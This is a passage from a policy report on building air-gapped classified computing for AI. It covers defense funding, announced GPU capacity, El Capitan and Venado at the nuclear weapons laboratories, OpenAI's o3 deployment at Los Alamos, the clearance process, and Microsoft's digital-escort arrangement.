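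That made the money uncertain. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion through reconciliation, but in June Novelly (2026) reported in *'A terrible risk'* that Senate appropriators doubted there would be another such bill for defense. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the use of reconciliation to fund defense. Almost a year after Congress passed an earlier round of reconciliation money, the Pentagon had obligated only half of it, a slower pace than is usual for its ordinary funds. The committee moved nearly $69 billion of the new request into the annual budget, and its published highlights list munitions, fighter jets and missile defense among the beneficiaries.

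In a June memorandum on AI in national security, the White House also told agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to protect frontier models and the data centers that run them, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An order to adopt AI faster can shorten approvals, but agencies still need funding for liquid-cooled data halls.

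### Capacity announced and capacity running

The largest published plan is an AWS program of up to $50 billion and 1.3 gigawatts, part of which is for the unclassified GovCloud. AWS announced it in November 2025 and planned to break ground in 2026.

In August 2026, AWS and Nvidia said they would also build "AI factories" for the US government with 100,000 GPUs, for work at IL6 and above. Amazon gives no location or completion date. The same announcement covers two million more GPUs for AWS's worldwide network in 2027 and 2028. According to *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026), these will be Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips. The government's GPUs may follow the same schedule, but neither company has promised that.

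One hundred thousand GPUs would be a big improvement for the agencies, but not by frontier training standards. A Blackwell B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100. If all the GPUs were B200s, they would match about 230,000 H100s, a little over a quarter of the computing power at New Carlisle. Newer chips would raise that figure, but the largest commercial sites will also have grown by the time the GPUs are running. The agencies' GPUs may also be spread over several sites and classification levels, in which case no single training run could use them all.

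CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to AI laboratories, is trying another route. In July 2026 it agreed with the defense contractor Leidos to put its platform in data centers accredited as SCIFs. Leidos's work will include accreditation and secure design. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the constraint is clearance rather than chips. This argument and the officials' description of a chip shortage can both be right, because CoreWeave has access to plenty of GPUs, but the agencies can't use them for classified work until they are in an accredited building with enough power and cooling.

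AWS also offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits in June, Defense One reported. Credits lower an agency's computing costs but don't add accelerators to a region that is full.

These announcements don't show how many accelerators are running in classified regions today. The vendors don't publish that number, and the government has good reason to keep it secret. The 100,000 GPUs and the 1.3 gigawatts should count as plans until there is evidence of a completed site.

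OpenAI wants the government to go beyond one-time purchases. In his letter, sent four days after the New York Times story, Lehane asked Congress and the administration to secure "strategic compute", a reserve of chips, data centers, energy and technical operators that would be ready before agencies needed it. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this, because it sells models that the agencies couldn't run without newer hardware. But OpenAI is right that new models arrive every few months while data centers take much longer to build.

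The comparison with oil is less convincing. Oil in a salt cavern is just as useful ten years later, but an accelerator loses much of its value within a few years. Lehane did say the computing should be "refreshable", which implies that the government would have to keep replacing it. Building halls with spare power and cooling and filling them in stages would make more sense, because the halls would stay useful across several generations of chips.

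### Which delays come from isolation?

At least five things slow classified AI: late budgeting, construction, accreditation, chip supply, and the work of adapting services to an isolated network. Public evidence doesn't show precisely how much of the delay each one causes, partly because they overlap. For example, a vendor has little reason to start construction without a funded order, and accreditation can't be finished until the data hall is built.

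Late budgeting was probably the biggest cause of the 2026 shortage. The administration published its fiscal 2025 budget request on March 11, 2024, a week before Nvidia announced Blackwell. The military then operated under a continuing resolution for all of fiscal 2025, which extended the previous year's funding and generally restricted new programs. The Pentagon's sovereign AI budget line had no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026. The intelligence agencies' budgets are secret, but officials told the New York Times that the agencies hadn't set aside enough money in past years for facilities that could take the new chips.

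A private laboratory doesn't have this problem. It still has to raise the money, but it can order next year's chips as soon as its board and lenders agree. The government could fix much of the problem without changing how isolation works, for instance by funding power and cooling several years ahead and choosing the chips later.

Isolation accounts for only part of the construction delay. Every developer that wants Grace Blackwell systems, isolated or not, needs halls with liquid cooling. Isolation adds vetted builders, stronger walls and inspections, and it prevents the owner from using space in an ordinary data center during construction. These additions cause much less delay if the designers include them from the beginning. Classified regions are often slow because the vendor builds the public version first and then a second, isolated one, whereas a laboratory that isolates its main cluster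 builds only one.

If a site like New Carlisle lost its value evenly over five years, three extra months of waiting would waste about $2 billion. A laboratory should therefore finish as much of its security testing as possible while contractors are still installing the accelerators.

The law doesn't require a private laboratory to get government accreditation for unclassified work. The defense act for fiscal 2026 sets mandatory timelines for cloud authorizations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), so Congress evidently considers the process too slow even for the government. A laboratory could have one security team make the decision instead of going through repeated reviews by several agencies. But some of the time in accreditation goes into finding real faults, so a laboratory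 that skipped the whole process would save months and might end up with a site that a competent spy could enter.

Limited chip supply affects everyone. Anthropic had outages in 2026 and sometimes had to ration Claude at busy times. Agencies are affected more because they order late and because a classified region can't use idle GPUs from the public cloud. Only the lack of access to idle GPUs results from isolation. A laboratory can deal with it by keeping spare accelerators inside the boundary, and it can place its main order as early as any other large buyer. It may also want to inspect hardware before installation, which would take time for each delivery but needn't interrupt work on the accelerators already inside.

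Isolation causes the delay in adapting services more directly than it causes the other delays, and this delay recurs because every new version has to cross the boundary. A training cluster needs relatively few services, and its researchers can write and change code inside, but it would still rely on outsiders for drivers, firmware and software libraries. If a new driver crashes a training run on an ordinary cluster, the supplier's engineers can log in, look at the fault and send a fix the same day. On an isolated cluster, staff may have to copy out a harmless part of the error log, wait for a fix, check it and carry it in. Two or three rounds of this could take a week.

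The delay that troubles agencies most is in getting new models. If a laboratory trained models inside its own isolated cluster, its researchers would have each new model first, and its outside customers would have to wait. To release a model for public use, the laboratory would have to move the weights to other secure sites or let customers' questions and answers cross the boundary. If it needed a month to approve each move, every new model would reach the market a month late, giving competitors that hadn't isolated their clusters a month's advantage.

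## Classified supercomputers at the nuclear weapons laboratories

The nuclear weapons laboratories buy a single machine, test it on an open network and then move it to a classified network, whereas cloud vendors usually build a public region first and an isolated copy later. El Capitan, the largest machine moved this way so far, has 44,544 accelerators and is the best public evidence that an operator can run tens of thousands of them in isolation.

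### Why weapons work needs large isolated machines

Lawrence Livermore in California and Los Alamos in New Mexico design nuclear explosives, and Sandia, based in Albuquerque, engineers most of the other parts of a weapon. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and none since. The laboratories judge whether aging weapons would still work by simulating them and comparing the results with records of those tests and with smaller experiments.

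A simulation divides the weapon into small cells and calculates how the material in each one moves, heats up and reacts over a series of very short time steps. Smaller cells give a more accurate answer but require much more computation. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions creates eight times as many and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work grows about sixteenfold. Neighboring cells also affect each other at every step, so the processors have to exchange data constantly over a fast network, which makes many small machines a poor substitute for one large one. Designers then repeat the calculation with different defects. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, says in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that the laboratory can give a simulated weapon a defect and then "blow it up 1000 different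 ways".

The rules on nuclear secrets require these machines to be isolated. New weapon design data is Restricted Data by default, so a simulation's output is already secret when the computer writes it to disk. Nobody can therefore run the calculation on an ordinary machine and pick out the sensitive results later.

The Energy Department grants its own clearances for Restricted Data. An L clearance covers only Confidential Restricted Data, while a Q clearance also covers Secret and Top Secret, the levels of most weapon design information. Someone with a Q clearance must still have a need-to-know and, for some subjects, a further approval under the department's "Sigma" categories. One category covers ways to defeat the devices that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. These rules don't physically stop a cleared user from copying files, as Wen Ho Lee did at Los Alamos in the 1990s.

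Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory separates its machines into three computing environments, two for classified work and one for unclassified work. El Capitan is in one of the classified environments, and a smaller related machine, Tuolumne, is in the unclassified one. The other classified environment is for Secret national security information, presumably work that doesn't involve Restricted Data.

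### El Capitan's year in the open

Livermore started with an upgrade that gave its computing center 85 megawatts of electrical and cooling capacity, according to Auten and Epperly's *The Road to El Capitan*. The laboratory finished the upgrade in 2022 for less than $100 million, about two years before El Capitan arrived. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which built El Capitan with AMD processors, had been supplying smaller test systems since 2021. Staff used these five systems to check whether the hardware, operating system and scientific programs worked together.

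*El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) gives the dates for the full machine. HPE delivered the computing hardware between March and May 2024, and HPE staff installed it. System administrators got access in June, and the first users followed on an open network. Livermore accepted the machine in October, which meant that the machine had substantially met the contract terms, and moved it onto the classified network in March 2025. The move happened on schedule, since officials had told reporters in December that they expected it in mid-March (Salem, 2024, *Wrap up*).

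Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online* reports that El Capitan cost $600 million. The machine draws about 30 megawatts at full load, around 3% of the New Carlisle figure. Each of its accelerators combines an ordinary processor and a GPU in one package and is roughly as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic used in AI training. By that measure, El Capitan has about 5% of New Carlisle's computing power.

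The first users reached El Capitan, the country's main weapons computer, through the Collaboration Zone, a part of the open network that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had designed for outside collaborators. The computer spent months on that network. According to an older Livermore notice, the zone was open to foreign nationals from countries the Energy Department considers sensitive, and could be reached from outside without a VPN (an encrypted connection into a private network). The rules may have tightened since that notice.

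The laboratory accepted this exposure because it makes debugging much easier. Engineers at HPE and AMD can log in to an unclassified machine and examine a fault without clearances, and some faults appear only at full size. For example, when a program starts on thousands of nodes (groups of four accelerators), every node may search the shared file system for the same files at once, which slows the start and disrupts other users' work. Livermore addressed this with Spindle, a program that copies the files to storage close to the nodes. LeGendre and Bertsch say that making it reliable enough to run by default took a lot of work. The team also improved the job scheduler to detect faulty hardware and stop sending work to it.

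Scientists used the same months for unclassified research. One team ran a fluid-mixing simulation with 97.5 billion cells on 2,048 nodes, fewer than a fifth of El Capitan's total, and got four times the throughput of 4,096 nodes on Sierra, the previous machine. In January 2025, a ServeTheHome journalist photographed the inside of El Capitan with a phone, in an area where the laboratory normally bans electronics (*They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer*, 2025).

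Livermore has for years run open science projects on its supercomputers before moving them to classified work. Sequoia made this switch in April 2013, and Johnston (2013) credits the early runs with preparing the system for weapons calculations.

An attacker who breaks in during the open period finds no weapons data, but could leave malicious software behind to act later. Operators can erase the disks and reinstall the operating system at the move, which would remove most such software, though altered firmware on a circuit board might survive. An AI developer who copied the sequence would therefore have to check the firmware on every board as part of the move, and keep valuable weights off the machine until then.

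### Why machines don't come back

Once a machine has processed Restricted Data, traces may remain on its drives, in its logs and in small memory chips that keep their contents without power. A storage device keeps the classification of the most sensitive data it has held until someone sanitizes or destroys it, and for solid-state drives NSA's standard calls for physical destruction. To return El Capitan to open use, staff would have to find every such component in 11,136 nodes and either replace it or show that it was clean. The laboratory would then have an old machine and no main computer for weapons simulation, so it is easier to leave El Capitan where it is and buy another machine for open research.

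When a supercomputer moves to a classified network, outside users lose access to it. Los Alamos National Laboratory moved a newer machine, Venado, onto a classified network in 2025, which cut off several research projects, according to Vox. Venado's earlier unclassified work included training a large AI model that, according to the laboratory, predicts how and when materials will fracture.

Livermore gets around this problem with Tuolumne, which stays on the open side permanently. Tuolumne has the same design and components as El Capitan at about a tenth of the size, and it ranked as the tenth-fastest supercomputer in the world, according to press coverage quoted by the blog The Million Dollar Way (2025).

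### Running and repairing an isolated machine

After the move, the vendors' engineers can't log in from their offices. Those who service the machine on site need Q clearances, or escorts who keep them away from classified information. The laboratory can rely on them less by doing more of the work itself. Livermore builds El Capitan's operating system from Red Hat Linux and handles its releases, testing and support. Trent D'Hooge, who leads El Capitan's system software work, told Auten and Epperly that the laboratory chose "to be in charge of our own destiny" and can now run the machine for at least ten years. Los Alamos National Laboratory has taken a similar approach and reports that most of its computing now runs on an open-source system for managing large machines.

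Livermore planned to keep Hetchy, one of the five early test systems, for trying out updates before installing them on El Capitan. If a classified program crashes on El Capitan, staff can try to reproduce the crash on Tuolumne with an unclassified program, and uncleared engineers can then examine it directly. This avoids the slow exchange of error logs and fixes across the boundary, but it won't help with faults that appear only when all of El Capitan's nodes are in use.

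Broken parts need more care than in an ordinary data center. The main memory attached to a processor loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a laboratory may be able to return a failed processor to the manufacturer. Failed drives keep their data, so classified sites normally retain and destroy them. The laboratories have therefore asked vendors in past purchases to identify every component that retains data without power.

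The laboratories don't appear to publish how many parts they replace or destroy, but if 2% of El Capitan's accelerators failed each year, staff would have to replace about 17 a week. At the same rate, New Carlisle's roughly 1.3 million chips would produce about 500 failures a week. Most failed accelerators wouldn't pose a serious leak risk, because they hold the weights in memory that empties when the power goes off. A drive with a saved copy of the weights is far more dangerous. The small chips that store firmware pose an intermediate risk, since they can't hold terabytes of weights but could easily hold an encryption key.

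El Capitan also belongs to a private network, like the ones that SIPRNet and JWICS users rely on. It serves all three laboratories, and staff in New Mexico use it over encrypted links. Los Alamos keeps some nuclear data that is too sensitive for an accessible network on magnetic tapes in a robotic library, which Grider showed to Vox's reporter.

Livermore also keeps adding smaller machines. Lynx, a cluster that entered service in 2026, will take some classified work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026). With Lynx available, a program that needs only a few hundred processors doesn't have to wait for time on El Capitan.

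### OpenAI's o3 on Venado

The Venado project shows how a private developer's weights can enter such a system. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) announced that the company would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on the machine, for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine an ordinary processor with a GPU, plus 920 chips without GPUs.

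Vox reports that OpenAI representatives delivered the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos by hand in May 2025, arriving with armed security and locked metal briefcases. This was about a month after o3's public release. The laboratory did not announce until August that o3 was running on a classified network. Vox dates Venado's move to August as well, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says only that it took place earlier in the year.

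After the delivery, a copy of the weights was on a government computer that OpenAI doesn't run. Public accounts don't explain who can read the files or whether OpenAI kept control of an encryption key. If it didn't, only the laboratory's security and the terms of the contract protected the weights against theft. The risk was probably reasonable, because the network is built to keep foreign intelligence services away from warhead designs and o3 was quickly losing value. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-5, the same month that Los Alamos announced the deployment. A developer would have more to lose by handing over a model it hadn't yet released.

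OpenAI said that researchers with security clearances would advise on safety and that the laboratories' use of the model in nuclear security would be carefully reviewed. It didn't specify the type of clearance. The type matters because someone can explain how a model behaves without seeing weapons data, but would need a Q clearance to read a conversation about warhead design. OpenAI can monitor its public service for misuse, but on a closed network it probably knows only what the laboratories choose to show its cleared staff.

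Scientists use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Los Alamos said the planned research subjects included the aging of plutonium and protection against biological threats. NNSA's acting head, Teresa Robbins, said the agency was using its computers and AI to analyze diagnostic data, design better experiments and run its facilities better. Grider told Vox he was surprised at how fast people came to depend on the model. By late 2026, the laboratories were reporting increased use of the models on Venado.

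All of this evidence concerns running a finished model. The weights of a running model don't change, so staff can install them once and leave them until the next version arrives. Training would have required a steady supply of new code and data, as well as many more accelerators. In his letter to Congress, Lehane called Venado an exception even for running models, because the government had few other machines ready.

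### The next machines and a cloud for nuclear secrets

Los Alamos is now buying its classified and unclassified machines as a pair. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in October that one machine, Mission, will do only classified work and replace the older Crossroads, while the other, Vision, will be available for unclassified research and have similar AI capabilities. HPE will build both with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Scientists will be able to train models and try out ideas on Vision before moving to what Nvidia calls "higher-consequence work". If this goes as planned, unclassified projects won't lose their computer as Venado's users did.

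The laboratory first expected both machines to be operating in 2027, but NNSA (2026) now expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. As at Livermore, the first parts will arrive earlier. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) describes a single test server due in summer 2026 and a two-rack system called Starlight, the first piece of Mission, due later in the year. Each new GPU should deliver more than 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's. Venado entered service in 2024, so a weapons laboratory that buys a machine every few years can fall far behind the newest chips between purchases.

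NNSA has also begun to use a commercial cloud for nuclear secrets. The environment it announced with AWS on June 30, 2026, is the first cloud authorized across the whole agency for Restricted Data at the Secret level. NNSA wants it to connect the laboratories with the plants that make weapon parts, so that designers and manufacturers can share engineering tools. It will also handle simulation, data analysis and NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI.

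The announcement gives no figures for the size of the cloud, so it adds little to the evidence on large isolated clusters. It does show that the agency with the strictest rules on secret information trusts a commercial vendor's cloud with some of that information, although it keeps its largest simulations on machines in its own buildings.

### Simulation and AI training compared

Weapons simulations and training runs place similar demands on hardware. Both keep thousands of processors working in step for long periods, and a single failure can stop the whole job and force a restart from a saved copy. El Capitan has special storage units beside its processors to make saving and restarting faster. Livermore's experience is strong evidence that this kind of computing can be done on an isolated system with about 44,000 accelerators.

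The largest AI sites have about 20 times that computing power. A site that size would need more cleared technicians, spare parts and inspections than any weapons laboratory has had to provide, though the additional machines themselves might be manageable if they were of the same design.

Weapons scientists and AI researchers differ more in how they work than in the hardware they use. Weapons codes last for decades, and their developers check changes carefully against old test results because they can't test a weapon to confirm that a new version is right. Users apply for time on El Capitan in planned campaigns. AI researchers rewrite their code daily, run many small experiments to plan the next large one, and often depend on outside software that changes every few weeks. A system like Hetchy can check an occasional operating system update before it goes inside, but it would need far more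 staff and automation to check ten new software packages a day for a research group.

The weapons laboratories use AI mainly to supplement simulation. Training a neural network was one of El Capitan's acceptance tests, but no laboratory has publicly reported training a frontier-scale language model on a classified machine. An official involved with Lynx told Nextgov/FCW that traditional scientific computing would be its "bread and butter" while staff worked out how to fit AI in.

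The laboratories' slow hardware turnover is probably the hardest part of their model to copy. Sierra worked for seven years before Livermore retired it in October 2025, according to *The Machine That Kept the Peace* (2026), a summary of a Wired article. Supercomputers at Los Alamos now last about three to five years on average, Vox reports. A laboratory has to move each machine across the boundary only once. A leading AI developer adds accelerators almost continuously and gets a new generation of chips about every year, so it would constantly be moving new hardware across.

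Administrators or users worked on El Capitan for about nine months before it left the open network. At the current rate of growth, the record for computing power at a single data center more than doubles in that time. Livermore didn't leave its machine idle during those months, and an AI developer wouldn't have to leave new accelerators idle either. It could bring each new building into service on an open network, where the chip supplier's engineers could fix the early faults while the building served older models to the public. It could then check the firmware, reinstall the software and connect the building to the isolated cluster. The laboratories have moved whole machines this way, though apparently never a new section of a cluster that was already running secret work.

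## Clearances and vendor staff

When El Capitan moved to its classified network, the HPE and AMD engineers who had been debugging it from their offices lost access. A vendor that runs a classified cloud region always works under that restriction. Nearly everyone who operates its machines needs a security clearance, which takes a contractor's employee more than six months on average to get, and many of the engineers who wrote its software don't have one.

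### What investigators check

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), an agency has to agree that a person's work requires classified information before that person can apply for a clearance. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations.

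A Secret investigation is mostly a check of records. Investigators compare the questionnaire with FBI and police files, credit reports, and information from employers and schools, and usually interview the applicant only if something needs explaining. A Top Secret investigation goes back further and adds interviews with the applicant, neighbors, colleagues and sometimes former spouses. In 2023 DCSA charged agencies $420 for a Secret investigation and $5,410 for a Top Secret one. The standards for access to SCI are stricter still, and some agencies, including the CIA and NSA, require a polygraph.

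A government adjudicator then decides whether to trust the applicant, using 13 guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, money, drugs and misuse of computers. A problem under one guideline doesn't automatically lead to refusal, because the adjudicator also considers how recent it was, whether it fits a pattern and whether anything reduces the concern. An old debt that the applicant is repaying, for example, may not matter much. An applicant can appeal a refusal within the agency, but courts generally won't review the decision.

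Until recently, investigators repeated the process at intervals, at least every five years for Top Secret. DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking records and alert security staff to possible problems, such as an arrest.

Continuous vetting can reveal a problem years earlier than the old system, but this helps only if someone acts on the alert. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), from the body that oversees vetting reform, shows that unfinished follow-up investigations tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. For anyone who wants to copy the system, the most important number is probably how quickly people lose access after a confirmed alert about an imminent threat. GAO's *Personnel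 Security Clearances* (2025) found that DCSA couldn't report this because its computer systems didn't record it.

### How long it takes and how many people have one

In 2026, DCSA gave an industry committee the latest average times, in days, for contractors' employees to get a first clearance, according to the recruitment site ClearanceJobs.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
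| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

Adjudication now takes longer than the investigation, so hiring more investigators would help less than one might expect.

Government-wide waits look much shorter, partly because the figures leave out the slowest 10% of cases. By that measure, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 85 days for Secret-level cases and 148 for Top Secret-level ones in the first three months of 2026, against targets of 40 and 75. The contractor averages are a better guide for a company planning to staff a data hall, since it would have to wait for its slow cases too.

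DCSA's backlog fell from about 259,000 investigations in late fiscal 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, then rose to 121,000 the next quarter. The council's supplement gives a figure of more than 152,000 for that quarter, perhaps because it includes more of the follow-up work on alerts.

All these numbers may be unreliable. GAO checked about 300 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal 2024 and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. Most of the errors in processing times came from a calculation method that didn't follow the official guidance, and much of the data that Congress and the public saw for 2020 to 2024 understated those times. Agency officials told GAO that they had corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onward.

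About 4.2 million people held clearances in October 2019, 1.4 million of them at Top Secret. According to an earlier ClearanceJobs article, more recent War Department data cover roughly 5.5 million people. The two counts aren't quite comparable because the newer one leaves out four intelligence agencies and includes people who have changed jobs or left but are still eligible. Only 2.2 to 2.4 million of the 5.5 million currently have access to classified information.

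That leaves more than three million people who have passed an investigation and aren't using the result. ClearanceJobs argues that employers who complain of a shortage are often failing to find these people. It makes its money by matching them with employers, but it has a point, because hiring someone who is already cleared avoids most of the wait. The War Department takes about two days to approve a transfer between its own organizations. The argument is weaker for a cloud vendor, because many of the three million are former soldiers, and a job such as repairing a distributed storage system takes technical skill as well as a clearance.

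### Clearing the company

An employer also needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, which applies to the company and is separate from the approval of its building. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, part of the federal rules for contractors, a company can't request one for itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, which must also need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. A company's wish to have its engineers vetted isn't such a purpose, so a laboratory that trains commercial models can't use the system simply as a screening service.

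The company must be organized and located in the United States. Its senior manager, security officer and the head of its insider threat program must have clearances too, and the last two must be US citizens.

Officials then ask whether foreign interests own, control or influence the company enough to endanger secrets. The company answers a questionnaire, the SF 328. Jones writes in *FOCI and the SF-328* that the February 2026 version has nine questions and that a single "yes" starts a review. If officials find the company under foreign control or influence, they must treat it as ineligible until it has protective measures, according to the eCFR. For example, the company might keep a foreign shareholder's representatives away from classified contracts or put cleared Americans in charge of a separate subsidiary.

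Several leading AI developers have taken money from state-backed funds in the Persian Gulf, so this review matters to them. Such funding evidently doesn't rule out classified work, since the Pentagon has made agreements for it with some of the same developers. DCSA's plan sets targets of vetting a company within 14 days in 90% of cases and having any protective measures in place within 45 days on average.

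### The jobs inside an isolated region

Technicians replace broken servers, drives and cables, and destroy drives that can't leave the site. Network engineers maintain the switches and encryptors, and storage engineers recover data when part of the system fails. Software operators install updates, watch for alarms and restart services. Supporting the accelerators' drivers and firmware usually takes an engineer from the chip vendor. Electricians, pipefitters and builders come back whenever a new generation of racks needs more power or cooling.

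Not all of these people need the same clearance. An administrator who can read any file on a server needs a clearance that matches the highest classification of the data on it. A pipefitter repairing a pump can often work under escort if nothing secret is visible.

Isolation also makes night shifts harder to fill. A global cloud company can pass problems from Seattle to Dublin to Hyderabad so that its engineers work mostly in the daytime. A classified region has to keep cleared people on duty in the United States at 3 a.m. There are 168 hours in a week, so one post staffed around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours each, and about five after vacations, illness and training. Ten such posts would take about 50 people. Posts that handle the most sensitive machines need twice as many people if the operator wants two-person integrity for that work.

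### Fixing software without its authors

Suppose a storage service in a Secret region starts losing requests the morning after an update. The operator on duty turns first to a runbook, the written instructions for known faults. It will probably call for restoring the previous version, which is often the right fix because updates cause many faults. When a classified NSA communications network went down in November 2026, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the outage to the patching of PHP, a common piece of web software (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

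If restoring the old version doesn't work, the operator has to exchange error logs and fixes with the software's author across the boundary. Before a log can leave, the operator removes anything secret, which can include the names of files, users and servers, and a reviewer checks the result.

Working out what to ask for is often the slow part. A developer with direct access can look at twenty things in ten minutes and follow up on whichever seems odd. An operator who doesn't know the software may send out the wrong log, and each mistake requires another transfer across the boundary. A vendor can reduce the delay by keeping the source code inside and teaching operators to read it, or by getting a clearance for at least one developer of each important service. That is expensive for a cloud with a hundred services. On a training cluster, the chip vendor's driver and firmware specialists are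 probably the hardest people to replace, and a laboratory could ask for a few of them to work permanently on site.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

Microsoft found a cheaper way to maintain some of the Defense Department's unclassified cloud systems. In July 2025 ProPublica, an investigative news organization, revealed that engineers abroad, including some in China, had helped with this work for nearly a decade by telling cleared Americans what to type.

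The Defense Department required anyone who handled its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident, but Microsoft depended on a global workforce. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with the government, told ProPublica that officials raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He said the labor costs would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government, and that supervising the foreign engineers was "the path of least resistance". Microsoft began using supervisors, known as digital escorts, around 2016, and staffing companies later hired many of them.

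An engineer in China would file a ticket to take on a repair, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. The two met in a video call. The engineer briefly described the job and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. At one contractor, Insight Global, a team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges with China-based staff each month. The company's job advertisement in January 2025 offered pay from $18 an hour, required a Secret clearance, and listed technical skills as "highly preferred" or "nice to have".

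"We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, agreed that an escort wouldn't know if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something else. But he thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

The systems were at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which are unclassified, though some of the data directly supports military operations. ProPublica didn't report any such escorting at IL6 or on Top Secret systems, and DISA said it took place only in "select unclassified environments". ProPublica also found no proof that an escorted engineer had attacked the government, though such an attack would be hard to recognize. The case is therefore evidence about escorting, but it doesn't show that foreign engineers reached SIPRNet, JWICS or the classified regions.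 ProPublica reported that Microsoft later confirmed it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, another service for unclassified government work.

Microsoft said that the foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems and that the escorts received training. It also cited an internal process called Lockbox that reviewed requests, software that checked code for vulnerabilities, and audit logs that recorded activity. Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, but this claim looks weak because ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Defense Department and found no mention of foreign engineers or operations in China.

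Several people had tried to raise the alarm. Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline in 2024. DISA's inspector general interviewed him under oath, then closed the case and referred it to management. A year later, DISA's spokesperson struggled to find anyone who had heard of digital escorts. The arrangement had passed an outside audit and, in theory, reviews by two government bodies, which reflects poorly on accreditation based on documents.

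Within days, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access Pentagon systems, according to ProPublica, and Microsoft said it would stop using China-based engineers for this work. In August the Pentagon sent Microsoft a formal warning, ordered an outside audit and began its own investigation. In September it banned all its technology vendors from using staff in China on its systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). Congress put a ban into law that December, in the defense act for fiscal 2026, and extended it to people in Russia, Iran and North Korea.

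### When an escort is worth having

An escort who can't judge a command adds little protection against the person who wrote it. A clearance is evidence that the escort is honest, not that the escort can read a script. NIST's guidance for on-site maintenance already called for escorts who were both cleared and "technically qualified". Microsoft's escorts were often cleared but not technically qualified. The bans remove the engineers who worried the Pentagon most, but an escort supervising an engineer in Canada needs just as much skill, because a foreign intelligence service might have recruited that engineer or taken over the engineer's computer.

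Defenders of escorting reply that the escort was never supposed to be the only safeguard. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the system, said its controls left minimal risk. Erickson made the more modest claim that an escort can't stop a developer from doing harm but provides "a recording and a witness". The recording is useful because an engineer who knows that every command is recorded has a good reason to behave, and investigators can use it later. But the escort who spoke to ProPublica, though sure that a malicious update would be caught, had no idea whether that would happen before it did damage. Discovering the theft of a model's weights in a log the next day would do little to limit the harm.

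Escorting could work much better if someone competent reviewed the commands first. The outside engineer would submit a script with an explanation, and a qualified engineer inside would read it, run it on a test copy of the system and approve it before an operator used it on the real one. The operator could approve harmless requests in advance, such as reading a temperature sensor, and reserve review for commands that change software or touch sensitive files. This is slower than pasting commands in unreviewed, and it needs the skilled insiders whom Microsoft was trying to avoid paying for. But one reviewer can check the work of many outside specialists, so it should still cost less than clearing an author for every service.

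Isolation also makes escorting safer, because a malicious command on an air-gapped cluster can't send the weights directly to a server abroad. The command could still corrupt a training run, weaken a security control or hide data for an accomplice to carry out, so the reviewer is still needed.

### Researchers who can't be cleared

AI developers depend heavily on people born outside the United States. The leading laboratories don't appear to publish their researchers' citizenship, but the country where researchers took their first degree is a reasonable substitute. MacroPolo, a think tank, looked at authors whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2022. Of those working at US institutions, 37% had taken their first degree in the United States, 38% in China and the rest in other countries. Some of the roughly 63% who first studied abroad will have become citizens since.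 If a third of them had, about 42% of the whole group would still be foreign nationals. The sample includes university researchers and is several years old, so the share at any one laboratory could be quite different.

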